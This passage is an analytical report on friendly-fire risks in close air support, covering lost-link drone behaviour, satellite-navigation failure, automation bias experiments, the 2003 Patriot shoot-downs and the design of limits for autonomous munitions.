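An Air Force intelligence analyst in Indiana was watching the same video. He wrote in a text chat that the figures were friendly and, a second later, that they were firing west, away from the Marines on the road. He then withdrew the first point, writing that he was "unable to discern who pers [personnel] are", but remained certain about the direction of fire.

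His messages went to a mission intelligence coordinator and a trainee in California, who could pass them to the drone crew. They thought the shots were going east, towards the Marines. The trainee asked the analyst to check again but did not relay his doubts. The analyst could not hear the radio traffic that would have told him a strike was close, and the pilot did not know anyone disagreed with him. PBS's *Two U.S. Soldiers Killed in Friendly Fire Drone Strike*, which draws on the newspaper's account, adds that Marine officers did not know of the doubts either.

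The analyst's retraction may have made his other observation, that the figures were shooting away from the Marines, look unreliable too. But that observation mattered whoever the figures were. If it was correct, the main reason for treating them as the enemy was in doubt, and the crew needed to know that even if the coordinator disagreed.

The battalion that controlled the platoon had also recently changed its procedures to prevent "delay of missions by injection of comments" from remote analysts, which made it less likely that anyone would speak up. The investigators thought that the analysts should have pressed their concerns harder, but the analysts said that they had been trained not to intervene when US troops were in danger unless they saw women and children or evidence of a possible war crime.

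The coordinator said, "We simply ran out of time." Eight minutes passed between the pilot's report and the authorisation, long enough to relay a one-line warning, though perhaps not to settle who was right. Huff later said that enemy fire had mostly died down and that he felt he had the situation under control.

The group heard that the missile would hit in 17 seconds. A corporal then found the target, Building 58, on his map and shouted that it was the wrong building. Building 58 was behind the group, not at the suspected Taliban position farther west. In the illustrative timetable above, the voice relay, command and weapon response alone take 14.5 seconds. The real warning started after the countdown had begun and would have had to pass through more people.

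The investigators put much of the blame on Huff for losing track of his men and criticised two sergeants for inaccurate radio reports, but found nobody culpably negligent. When the pilot watched the recording, he saw that the flashes pointed away from the road, and could not explain how he had seen the opposite. Better video might not have saved the two men, because the existing video already showed the direction of the flashes.

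A warning that arrives can still fail to prevent an attack. The Los Angeles Times also describes an earlier attack on an Afghan civilian convoy, in which a Predator pilot and an Army captain disregarded analysts who had reported seeing children. At least 15 people died.

### What an aircraft does after losing contact

A crew who lose contact with a JTAC can decide what to do next. An uncrewed aircraft follows a response that someone chose beforehand.

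| Lost-link behaviour | When it helps | When it endangers friendly troops |
|---|---|---|
| Return | It takes an armed aircraft away from a situation that nobody can update | Its route home may cross artillery fire or pass over troops who don't recognise it, and the supported unit loses its help |
| Wait | Contact may come back after a short outage | It may block artillery fire, and it may resume an old task after troops have moved |
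| Continue to a fixed target | Jamming cannot cancel an attack that troops urgently need | Nobody can abort if friendly troops reach the target first |
| Continue searching | It can still find an enemy that has moved | Friendly troops may enter the search area, and the aircraft cannot learn that they are there |

According to Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, some drones in Ukraine keep flying when jamming begins, while others return to the last place where they had a stable signal. The software described in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* lets a drone navigate by camera and continue its mission when jamming has blocked every radio and satellite-navigation link, which also means that an operator can no longer call off the attack.

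A drone that keeps searching for targets after losing its link poses the most risk when its instructions are broad. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) repeats a manufacturer's claim that ten drones flew towards the front near Bakhmut with orders to destroy everything they met. This was a planned test rather than a response to a lost link, but a drone with such orders would be no safer for friendly troops after losing contact.

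A JTAC may not know which lost-link behaviour is active, even if the crew reported it at check-in. The setting may change between the search and the attack, or a remote crew may change it and forget to tell the JTAC. Many systems also wait for a set time before treating a link as lost. If that time is 20 seconds, the aircraft is still carrying out its last order 15 seconds after the link drops and is flying home after 25, but the JTAC hears nothing in either case.

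Links can also fail in only one direction. If the aircraft receives commands but its replies do not get through, the JTAC may think the aircraft has started its lost-link behaviour when it is still following commands. If its replies get through but commands do not, the JTAC may see normal reports from an aircraft that can no longer receive an abort call.

The safest course for the troops depends on what the aircraft is doing. Moving back from the target makes sense if the aircraft is continuing to a fixed point. If it is still searching, the same move could take them into the search area. Staying put is safe only if the aircraft's record of their position is right.

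The enemy can also exploit a predictable response. A Ukrainian officer told Laichter and Moroziuk that his unit had kept Russian drones circling until they ran out of fuel. He also described drones that accepted false commands as if they came from their own operator. A lost-link behaviour does not protect against false commands, because the aircraft does not detect a lost link.

Some drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), they now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable is immune to jamming, but it carries both video and commands, so the operator loses both if it breaks.

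### When satellite navigation fails

A drone programmed to return home when it loses its control link may be unable to do so if it loses satellite navigation at the same time, because it must know where it is. If the same interference disrupts both signals, the drone can lose both the link and its safeguard against losing the link, which is a common-cause failure.

Interference can block satellite signals or replace them with false ones. A receiver can report the failure when it gets no signal, but if it accepts false signals, it shows a wrong position that looks as precise as a correct one. Every distance the aircraft calculates from that position is also wrong.

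Most GPS-guided weapons also carry inertial sensors, which estimate position by measuring movement since the last known point. Small errors in that estimate accumulate. If the estimated speed is wrong by a constant 0.5 metres per second, the position error is 15 metres after 30 seconds and 300 metres after ten minutes. A falling bomb drifts much less than a loitering munition with sensors of the same quality because its flight is shorter. In practice the speed error usually grows too, so the position error on long flights is larger than this calculation gives.

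The Joint Direct Attack Munition is a kit that adds GPS guidance to ordinary bombs. According to the US Air Force's public fact sheet, half the bombs should land within 5 metres of the aim point with satellite signals, and within 30 metres without them on flights of up to 100 seconds. This is consistent with modest drift on short flights. The 30-metre figure assumes that the aircraft gave the bomb an accurate position at release, which would be false if interference had already corrupted the aircraft's own position data.

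Some weapons have performed worse in combat. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, that fewer than 10 percent of GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells were hitting their targets before Ukraine stopped using them in 2023. The figure doesn't show how many of the misses landed short of the target, where they might have fallen among friendly troops.

### Troops who disable their own side's drones

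Interference often comes from friendly forces. Zhluktenko told Baker that Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drones use the same frequencies as Russia's Zala drones, so jamming aimed at a Zala also jams a Shark. He said frightened infantry sometimes jam every frequency they can.

In UNIAN's *Українські військові розповіли BI, як знищують на фронті дрони на оптоволокні*, a Ukrainian retelling of a February 2026 Business Insider report, soldiers say that they cut every fibre-optic cable they find, whichever side's drone it may be guiding. So many old cables lie on the ground that they cannot tell which are in use. They treat a drone as hostile if they are unsure whose it is.

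In May, UNIAN summarised another Business Insider report, in which Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone manufacturer Frontline Robotics called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. He thought shooting was often justified when something resembling a drone was less than 100 metres away and approaching. Nobody quoted in the report could give a total. Rozhkov's company would know about many losses, but his ranking of the causes is an impression that no published figures support.

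Ground robots seem to have less of this problem. DevDroid, which makes such robots, told Business Insider that mistakes had happened but that it did not believe soldiers were deliberately firing on its machines out of confusion.

Russian troops reportedly have the same problem. United24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* says that mobile fire groups often don't know the flight paths of friendly drones. It also says that soldiers pass off the wreckage of drones they shoot down as Ukrainian to collect rewards, which would give them a reason not to report the mistake. United24 Media is linked to the Ukrainian state and cites The Moscow Times, so the claim needs more support.

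Most of these incidents destroy equipment and hurt nobody, but jamming a friendly drone can indirectly endanger troops if it triggers the drone's lost-link behaviour. A platoon that jams everything overhead may send one neighbouring unit's drone home and leave another flying towards a target, with no one able to cancel the attack. The platoon acted sensibly and both drones followed their programs, so this is a coupling failure between units that may never have communicated.

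Drone operators sometimes send neighbouring units the time and direction of a flight so they hold their fire. Ukraine's battle-management system, Delta, also has a map layer for tracking and managing its own drones. Both measures should help when soldiers have time to check them. A soldier who hears a drone in the last 100 metres of its approach probably won't check a map, and the map may be out of date if jamming has cut off its updates.

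### How people and programs respond to silence

In ordinary close air support under Type 1 or 2 control, a crew who call "in" and hear no clearance may not release a weapon. Under Type 3 control, a clearance can cover several attacks, and a radio failure does not necessarily withdraw it. The crew therefore need to know beforehand whether the clearance still applies if they lose contact.

When a link drops, crews can try another frequency, ask a second aircraft to relay, or fly clear of a ridge that blocks the signal. When contact returns, they can ask what has changed before they resume the attack. People do not always take these steps. In the 2014 B-1B strike, for example, the JTAC failed to change frequency.

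Fatigue and workload don't affect an aircraft's programmed response to a lost link. If every aircraft of one type turns to the same heading and height 20 seconds after losing contact, artillery staff can keep that route clear. A human crew may make a better choice, but people on the ground can't predict it as reliably. The advantage disappears if the JTAC doesn't know the programmed response or if the aircraft can't navigate well enough to follow it.

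A clearance with an expiry time could combine some of the strengths of both. The JTAC and the aircraft would agree before the attack that permission ends at 2.20 pm unless the JTAC renews it. Both sides could tell from a clock when permission had ended, even with every link down. After contact returned, the aircraft would need current friendly positions and a new clearance before attacking.

An expiry time would also let an enemy stop an attack by jamming the link until the time ran out. For a unit about to be overrun, losing air support may be more dangerous than an attack based on positions two minutes old. The ground commander would have to weigh those risks while the radio still worked, when setting the expiry time.

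## How operators accept or reject machine recommendations

Even with a working link, a controller has to decide, often within seconds, whether to accept a target or action proposed by a decision aid, reject it or look for more evidence.

Controllers can accept a bad recommendation or reject a good one. Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a pilot may see no friendly symbols near the target and so never ask the JTAC about troops who are there.

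The opposite mistake is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower version, in which the system's data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew acted on mistaken reports from its own members that the aircraft was descending towards them.

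### Bainbridge on watching and taking over

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, she observed, but they leave people the parts that they could not work out how to automate. People must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes this remaining work harder in several ways:

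- **Attention:** People cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.
- **Practice:** Skills fade without use, and machines tend to fail in unusual conditions that demand more skill than normal.
- **Takeover:** Someone who has been in control knows what has just happened and what is likely to happen next. Someone who takes over suddenly must first work that out while the situation keeps changing.
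- **Checking:** If a machine decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person cannot repeat its reasoning and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at intervening.

Suppose an autonomous aircraft has chosen its targets correctly on 20 attacks. On the next attack, it finds two similar vehicles and gives the JTAC 15 seconds to pick one. The JTAC has to recall where the platoon is, what limits the aircraft is under and whether artillery is firing nearby. A JTAC who had spent the previous five minutes talking a pilot onto the target would already know most of this. The aircraft could give the JTAC more time by sending the request while it is still holding, before the final run.

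In her paper, Bainbridge argues about where difficulties will arise but doesn't say how often they cause accidents. Airliners became more automated and much safer in the decades after she wrote, so her argument is better read as a guide to designing and training for automation than as a case against it.

### Showing evidence or recommending an action

A decision aid can show a JTAC evidence, such as a thermal image of a vehicle and the last reported position of each friendly unit, with the age of each report. It can also give only a recommendation, such as "attack vehicle 4". The JTAC can use a recommendation more quickly, but may have no way of knowing if the software relied on a ten-minute-old friendly position.

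In a 2007 experiment, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared aids that recommend decisions with one that only organises information. While keeping up with a second task, eighteen participants did a simulated command task in which they identified the most dangerous enemy unit and matched a friendly unit to attack it. They worked sometimes unaided and sometimes with one of four aids. One aid organised information about the possible pairings. The other three recommended pairings by ranking them all, showing a few of the best or giving a single choice. The aids were right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other.

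When the aids were right, participants decided faster than they did unaided. When an aid that was right 80 percent of the time made a mistake, participants' accuracy fell more with the three recommending aids than with the information aid. At 60 percent reliability, mistakes reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid.

A likely explanation is that people using the information aid still had to look at the figures, so they sometimes noticed that something was wrong. That advantage would shrink when the figures were often wrong. A simulation with eighteen people cannot show how large the effect would be in combat, but the direction of the effect is consistent with Bainbridge's point about checking.

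Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller*, found that air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand. Their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. Automation that missed conflicts tended to do more harm than automation that raised false alarms, but this difference was marginal and could be due to chance.

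*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007) concludes that engineers can heavily automate information gathering and analysis, but should automate decisions only moderately unless the automation is fully reliable. For a JTAC, this would favour software that displays a vehicle's distance from every known friendly position over software that displays only "safe to attack". The distances take longer to read, which is a real drawback when troops are under fire.

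### When "unknown" can mean a friend

Some combat identification devices send a signal to a soldier or vehicle and identify it as a friend if a transponder replies. If no reply comes, the device displays "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested how people use such a device in a 2009 experiment. Twenty-four participants decided whether to shoot at figures in a simulation, with and without the aid. When the aid gave an "unknown" reading, the figure was an enemy 67 percent of the time in one condition and 80 percent in the other. The researchers told half the participants which percentage applied.

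Researchers measured response bias, meaning how readily a person shoots when the evidence is unclear. It makes sense to shoot more readily when a target the aid labels "unknown" is an enemy four times in five than when it is an enemy two times in three. Participants who were told the figure made this adjustment better than those who had to work it out. Their reliance on the aid was linked to how much they trusted it, but not directly to how reliable they believed it was. Stating a reliability figure therefore helps, though people may not act on the number alone.

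Even an 80 percent chance that an "unknown" is an enemy is a poor basis for an attack near friendly troops, because one in five would be someone else. The B-1B crew got a similar reading in 2014 when they saw no strobes on the ridge. A stated percentage also becomes misleading if the mix of friends and enemies changes, as in the false-alarm arithmetic for target recognition.

### Civilians and cadets on the same task

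*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest study of automation bias in a military setting, tested 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten timed rounds with part of the aircraft hidden.

In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and participants read either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that testing was still under way. Whatever they had read about the adviser, the advice was randomly generated and correct only about half the time.

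Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. In rounds with AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little. Some people switched to the right answer, so not every switch reflects automation bias.

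Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

| | Matched civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
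| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all the trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted chance of switching to AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all the trials counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The predicted chances are the more useful measure of automation bias because they cover only trials in which the advice was wrong. By that measure, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to be misled.

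The figures of about 45 percent are doubtful evidence of distrust. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. Yet 236 cadets completing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of every nine, would produce about 524 trials with advice, and they counted 516. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was already right and kept the same answer would count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from cadets' confidence in their own answers.

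Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including teaching about AI, may explain the cadets' better results. That is possible, but the cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians' practice score of 52 percent is close to guessing when there are two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. But the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. In that analysis, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the case that AI education explains the cadets' results. The civilians had also taken part three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

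Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser, whether human or AI, was described as well tested. Well-tested and untested advisers were equally likely to be wrong in the experiment, so the description was no guide to accuracy there, though relying on it would be sensible if it were true.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado, which a battery mistook for a missile in March, and the second was a US Navy F/A-18 in April. The Tornado's crew and the F/A-18's pilot died. Both were air defence incidents, not close air support. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

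Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s, led the US Army's review of how its operators had performed. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft and missiles share the sky and are easier to confuse. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

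The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its Tornado inquiry in 2004, and the US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in 2005. Together with Hawley's account, these reports point to four distinct problems.

| Problem | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, were so broad that a descending aircraft fitted them | Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile |
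| Identification | The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic query, probably because of a power failure | A real missile would not have answered either, so silence would have raised no doubt |
| Training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system | Crews had the same kind of training |
| Operating mode | The crew chose to fire, without their battery's usual links to headquarters | The battery was in automatic mode, and an order to get ready caused it to fire |

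The electronic query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), works much like the combat identification devices that soldiers use. The British inquiry found that the battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query that might have identified the Tornado. The Defense Science Board concluded that IFF had performed poorly and that exercises had already revealed the problem. Horowitz and Kahn also list IFF among the causes, while Hawley concentrates on operators and organisation.

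The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. The British inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft because its flight path was changing. Narrower classification criteria or a working transponder could also have prevented the attack, even if the crew's judgement had been no better.

The F/A-18 shootdown is the clearer case of a coupling failure. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. When the false missile track appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director wanted only to prepare. But standby was the only thing preventing a launch, so a battery in automatic mode would fire once its launchers were ready. The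 interceptor flew towards the false track, found no ballistic missile there and homed in on the F/A-18.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because there had been enough evidence to stop the attack after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and a product of hindsight. Both can be partly right, because the director may have missed a chance to abort, but he also either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The new safeguard depended on his knowing that.

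Hawley attributes the training problem to the Army's confidence after the 1991 Gulf War. The Army gave crews less training and used less experienced people, and its own inquiry later criticised "rote drills" that left little room for critical thinking. Major General Michael Vane described the crews' working conditions as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", which is an example of Bainbridge's problem of attention and sudden takeover.

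Hawley had a personal stake in the outcome because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But his account is more convincing because he identified these weaknesses 11 years before the deaths. He also acknowledges that his field predicts the kinds of error well but their number and timing badly.

The second shoot-down led to the opposite problem, distrust of the system. The Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. The restriction did no harm because no more ballistic missiles arrived, but if they had, people might have died because of this distrust too.

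### What carries over from air defence

Several differences limit the comparison between Patriot and close support. A Patriot crew under missile attack may have to fire within a minute to survive, whereas a JTAC can usually hold the aircraft. Under Type 1 or 2 control, the aircraft cannot attack until the JTAC clears it. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless the operator stops it, so a distracted operator permits an attack by doing nothing. Friendly aircraft usually carry transponders, but many soldiers on foot do not. Software that treats a missing transponder reply as a sign of an enemy would therefore be more dangerous in close support than it was in 2003.

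The confusion over "ready" could arise in close air support without Patriot's technology. Suppose a JTAC tells an autonomous aircraft to "prepare to attack" and the aircraft begins its final run because nothing else in its instructions prevents it. To avoid this, the JTAC would need to know how the aircraft will respond to an order before giving it. A human pilot who was unsure could ask whether "prepare" meant "begin the run".

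*Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) lists overtrust, poor understanding of the system, lack of time and inadequate training among the causes of friendly fire by air defence systems. It also reports that the US Army still judges the readiness of Patriot units by the condition of their equipment. A unit could therefore score well even if its crews had never practised stopping a mistaken launch.

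### Speed and quality in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested decision aids in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The experiments concern battle management, in which staff assign aircraft and weapons to threats over a wide area, rather than the control of attacks near troops.

In June 2025, at Nellis Air Force Base, the 805th Combat Training Squadron tested software that worked out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable. Aerospace America reports that average decision time fell to a seventh. The article comes from an engineering committee that promotes human-machine teaming. It also claims that solutions improved, but it gives no comparison group or error rate and does not identify who measured the results.

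In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude said that in a DASH experiment software had produced ten plans in about 10 seconds, while people had taken about 16 minutes to produce three. He added that not all of the software's plans were workable. Some, for example, proposed using infrared-guided weapons in cloud. For a later DASH run, the Air Force reported that 97 percent of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of those that people produced unaided. This comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several programs against people in general, and the Air Force was reporting on its own experiment.

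The speed gain is too large to dismiss, even with weak reporting. The quality figures are less certain, and neither result measures how often a person would catch a bad plan among ten plausible ones. If checking each plan properly takes 90 seconds, checking ten takes 15 minutes, which uses up nearly all the time the software saved.

### Old data in the Minab school strike

The deep strike on the school in Minab, Iran, is relevant here because it bears on which errors checking can catch when target data are old. No published finding establishes that AI caused the strike.

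Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian naval base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A target file from before the wall appeared would have been about ten years out of date. This fits the claim by former officials that outdated data were to blame, but the images cannot confirm what was in the planners' files.

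Even a careful reviewer who compared the proposed target with an old file would have found that they matched. A recent image would have shown the wall and prompted the reviewer to ask what the building was now used for. Finding such an image takes time, and the US military was trying to save time. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System to deliver information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Those reports describe the whole campaign, so they don't show that software selected the school or that a hurried reviewer approved it.

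Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The warning is most persuasive where the approver sees only the data the software used. In close support, a friendly position that is several minutes old poses the same problem as an outdated target file.

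### Whether review becomes approval by habit

Critics of decision aids argue that people who review hundreds of mostly correct recommendations will start approving them by habit. Supporters reply that the aids reduce workload and error. Both claims can be true of the same system, as a simple formula shows:

error rate = (1 − r)a + rb

Here r is the share of recommendations that are right, a is the share of wrong ones that the controller accepts, and b is the share of right ones that the controller rejects. The formula assumes that a controller who rejects a wrong recommendation then chooses correctly.

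Suppose a controller working alone makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and compare two invented aids:

| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are right | 80% | 98% |
| Wrong ones accepted | 40% | 90% |
| Right ones rejected | 5% | 1% |
| Errors in 1,000 decisions | 120 | 28 |

The controller reviews Aid A's recommendations more critically than Aid B's but makes 28 errors with it, more than when working alone. In 18 of these, the controller accepts a wrong recommendation, and in the other 10, the controller rejects a right one. With Aid B, the controller approves almost everything and makes far fewer errors. In close support, accepting a bad target is likely to be worse than rejecting a good one, because it may kill friendly troops, while a wrong rejection usually delays help.

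Aid B's reviewer stops only 2 of every 20 wrong recommendations, so a commander should not treat that review as a strong safeguard. The 18 accepted errors may also come from one software fault and occur on the same afternoon, whereas a tired controller's own errors are more likely to be scattered.

The evidence on whether people behave like Aid B's reviewer is mixed. Patriot crews did, but their training had encouraged it. The cadets mostly resisted wrong advice, but the advice was wrong half the time, and their median time on the survey was 12 minutes, far too short for a habit to form. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This suggests that a good safety record can weaken the checking needed to catch a rare failure.

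Reports from the war in Gaza are often cited as evidence that operators approve machine recommendations out of habit, though they concern planned strikes rather than close support. Early accounts claimed that Israeli officers spent only seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had identified as a target. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post report, consider that claim probably wrong. They attribute the results to the confidence level commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, stricter review by individual officers would not have solved the problem, because the officers were applying the threshold they had been given.

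Reducing an operator's workload helps only if it leaves time to check the machine's recommendations. If an aid cuts a JTAC's work on each target from six minutes to two, the JTAC could use the four minutes saved to ask the platoon for its current position. If headquarters instead sends three times as many targets, the JTAC has no more time for checking than before and three times as many chances to approve a wrong target.

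## Directing autonomous aircraft and munitions after the order is given

After a controller approves an attack, an autonomous aircraft still makes some choices itself. The controller can influence those choices through limits set before launch and through later corrections while a link lasts.

### Turning an order into limits

A ground commander might tell a pilot to stop enemy vehicles from reaching a bridge. The pilot can work out most of how to do that from the briefing and what is visible on the ground. For an autonomous aircraft, someone has to turn that purpose into limits that software can test.

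Suppose a platoon is on the west bank of a stream, and a JTAC wants a loitering munition to search the east bank. The JTAC's order might contain these limits:

| Limit | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A square 1 km on each side, with the bridge halfway along its western edge | Who else may enter |
| Time | 2.00 to 2.20 pm | Whether the reason for attacking still holds |
| Target class | Armoured vehicles and military trucks | Whose vehicles they are |
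| Priority | Armoured vehicles first | Whether a truck has become the greater threat |
| Stopping conditions | An abort call, the end of the time window, or a reported friendly position within 400 m of the target | Troops whose positions never reach the munition |

If the enemy vehicles turn round and drive away, a pilot may realise that the bridge is no longer in danger and ask whether to continue. The munition would still attack, because the vehicles still meet every limit. The JTAC could add a rule that only westbound vehicles count, but the munition would then spare a truck that had stopped to unload mortars. Each added rule deals with a case that someone anticipated.

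Limits can also conflict. If the only armoured vehicle is 390 metres from friendly troops and a truck is 600 metres away from them, the munition could move on to the truck or end the search. Both responses are reasonable, so the JTAC needs to know which one the software will carry out.

The drones in the Bakhmut test had orders to destroy everything they met, with almost no limit on target class. According to the manufacturer's account in Small Wars Journal, they killed two Russian soldiers, and the test was a one-off.

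### When friendly troops enter the area

At 2.08 pm the platoon leader sees the enemy pull back and sends four soldiers across the bridge in a truck to hold the far end. The truck has no tracking device. At 2.10 pm the munition detects a military truck inside the area and the time window, with no friendly position reported within 400 metres. This meets all of its limits, so it attacks.

A pilot overhead might have seen the truck come from the friendly side, heard the platoon leader mention it on the radio, or noticed soldiers getting out and facing east. But pilots can miss such clues too, as two A-10 pilots did when they attacked US Marines at Nasiriyah.

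The munition needs at least one of these to avoid the mistake:

- a position report from the truck that identifies it as friendly;
- a new boundary, or an order to hold fire, from someone entitled to give it;
- a rule that any vehicle arriving from the west needs fresh approval, and a sensor that was watching the bridge at the time.

The rule about vehicles from the west comes closest to what a pilot would infer, but it works only if someone foresaw the crossing before launch.

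Position reports also need an allowance for movement. If a friendly unit could have moved in any direction since its last report, the munition should avoid targets within:

excluded distance = safe distance + speed × (age of report + time to impact)

For a truck that can travel at 10 metres per second, with a report 60 seconds old and 10 seconds to impact:

400 m + 10 m/s × (60 s + 10 s) = 1,100 m

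If the truck last reported from the bridge, the excluded distance around it covers the entire square except for slivers at the two far corners. For soldiers on foot moving at 1.4 metres per second, the excluded distance is 498 metres, which leaves about three-fifths of the square open to attack. If the truck's report is 5 seconds old, its excluded distance falls to 550 metres. Frequent reports therefore protect the truck and let the munition attack enemies that would be off limits with an old report.

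### Predictability, direction and shared understanding

Researchers use the term "joint activity" for work in which people depend on one another's actions and have to coordinate them. In 2005 the psychologist Gary Klein and three colleagues identified three requirements for it:

- **Mutual predictability:** Each party can anticipate what the others will do.
- **Directability:** The parties can change one another's actions as conditions change.
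- **Common ground:** They share enough knowledge and assumptions to understand one another, and they repair misunderstandings when these appear.

Klein and his colleagues also described how common ground can fail without anyone noticing. One person assumes that another has some information. The other lacks it and doesn't know to ask, and the first takes the absence of a question as a sign that all is well. The platoon leader could make this mistake by assuming that the munition's operator knows about the truck. The absence of a query from the munition would seem to confirm this, although nothing would prompt its software to send one about a truck that nobody reported.

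The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2021 report by a US expert committee, applies similar ideas to AI. Team members who share a mental model, meaning a similar understanding of the task and of each other's roles, can anticipate what the others need. The committee judged that a team of people and AI would outperform either alone only if the people could do four things:

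- understand and predict the AI's behaviour;
- trust it to an appropriate degree;
- make accurate decisions from what it tells them;
- control it in good time.

These conditions are the committee's judgement, and the National Academies acknowledge that no model yet measures how much each part of teamwork contributes. The conditions are still useful as questions to ask before a mission. In the bridge example, the JTAC could predict that the munition would attack a truck, but only someone who knew about the crossing and had a working link could have stopped it.

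The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling such systems teammates because he thinks the word misleads users about what a machine can do. He prefers terms such as "supertools", which convey that people are in charge. The committee agreed that current AI falls well short of a good teammate, but thought the comparison helped designers see what was missing. Shneiderman's concern is especially relevant in close support, where a JTAC who thinks of the munition as a wingman may expect it to recognise a friendly truck the way a human wingman might. Designers can use the committee's conditions without encouraging that expectation.

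Predictability and directability can also conflict. If the JTAC, the operator and headquarters can all change the search area, any of them can correct a mistake, but the platoon may no longer know which area is in force. One way to avoid this is to let anyone stop an attack but only one person change its limits.

### Finding missing information and authority

Analysts can use interdependence analysis to find such gaps before a mission. They break the mission into small tasks and list what each requires. For each task, they record who performs it and who could help. They then ask what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct for that arrangement to work.

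Drake, Gatlin and colleagues, five US Army majors studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, applied the method to a future US Marine Corps mission in *USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft* (2022). In this type of mission, called strike coordination and reconnaissance, aircraft find targets and arrange attacks on them, usually away from friendly troops. The team imagined a crewed aircraft that launches an unarmed drone, with a ground control station overseeing both. The drone would find and report targets, but the aircraft's crew would decide whether to attack and would fire the weapons.

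Several of the gaps they found concerned information:

- Aviators' radio messages often rely on unspoken context, which the drone does not understand, so people have to state it.
- A network's automatic receipt does not show that the crew and the drone have understood a message. Designers need an equivalent of the spoken readback.
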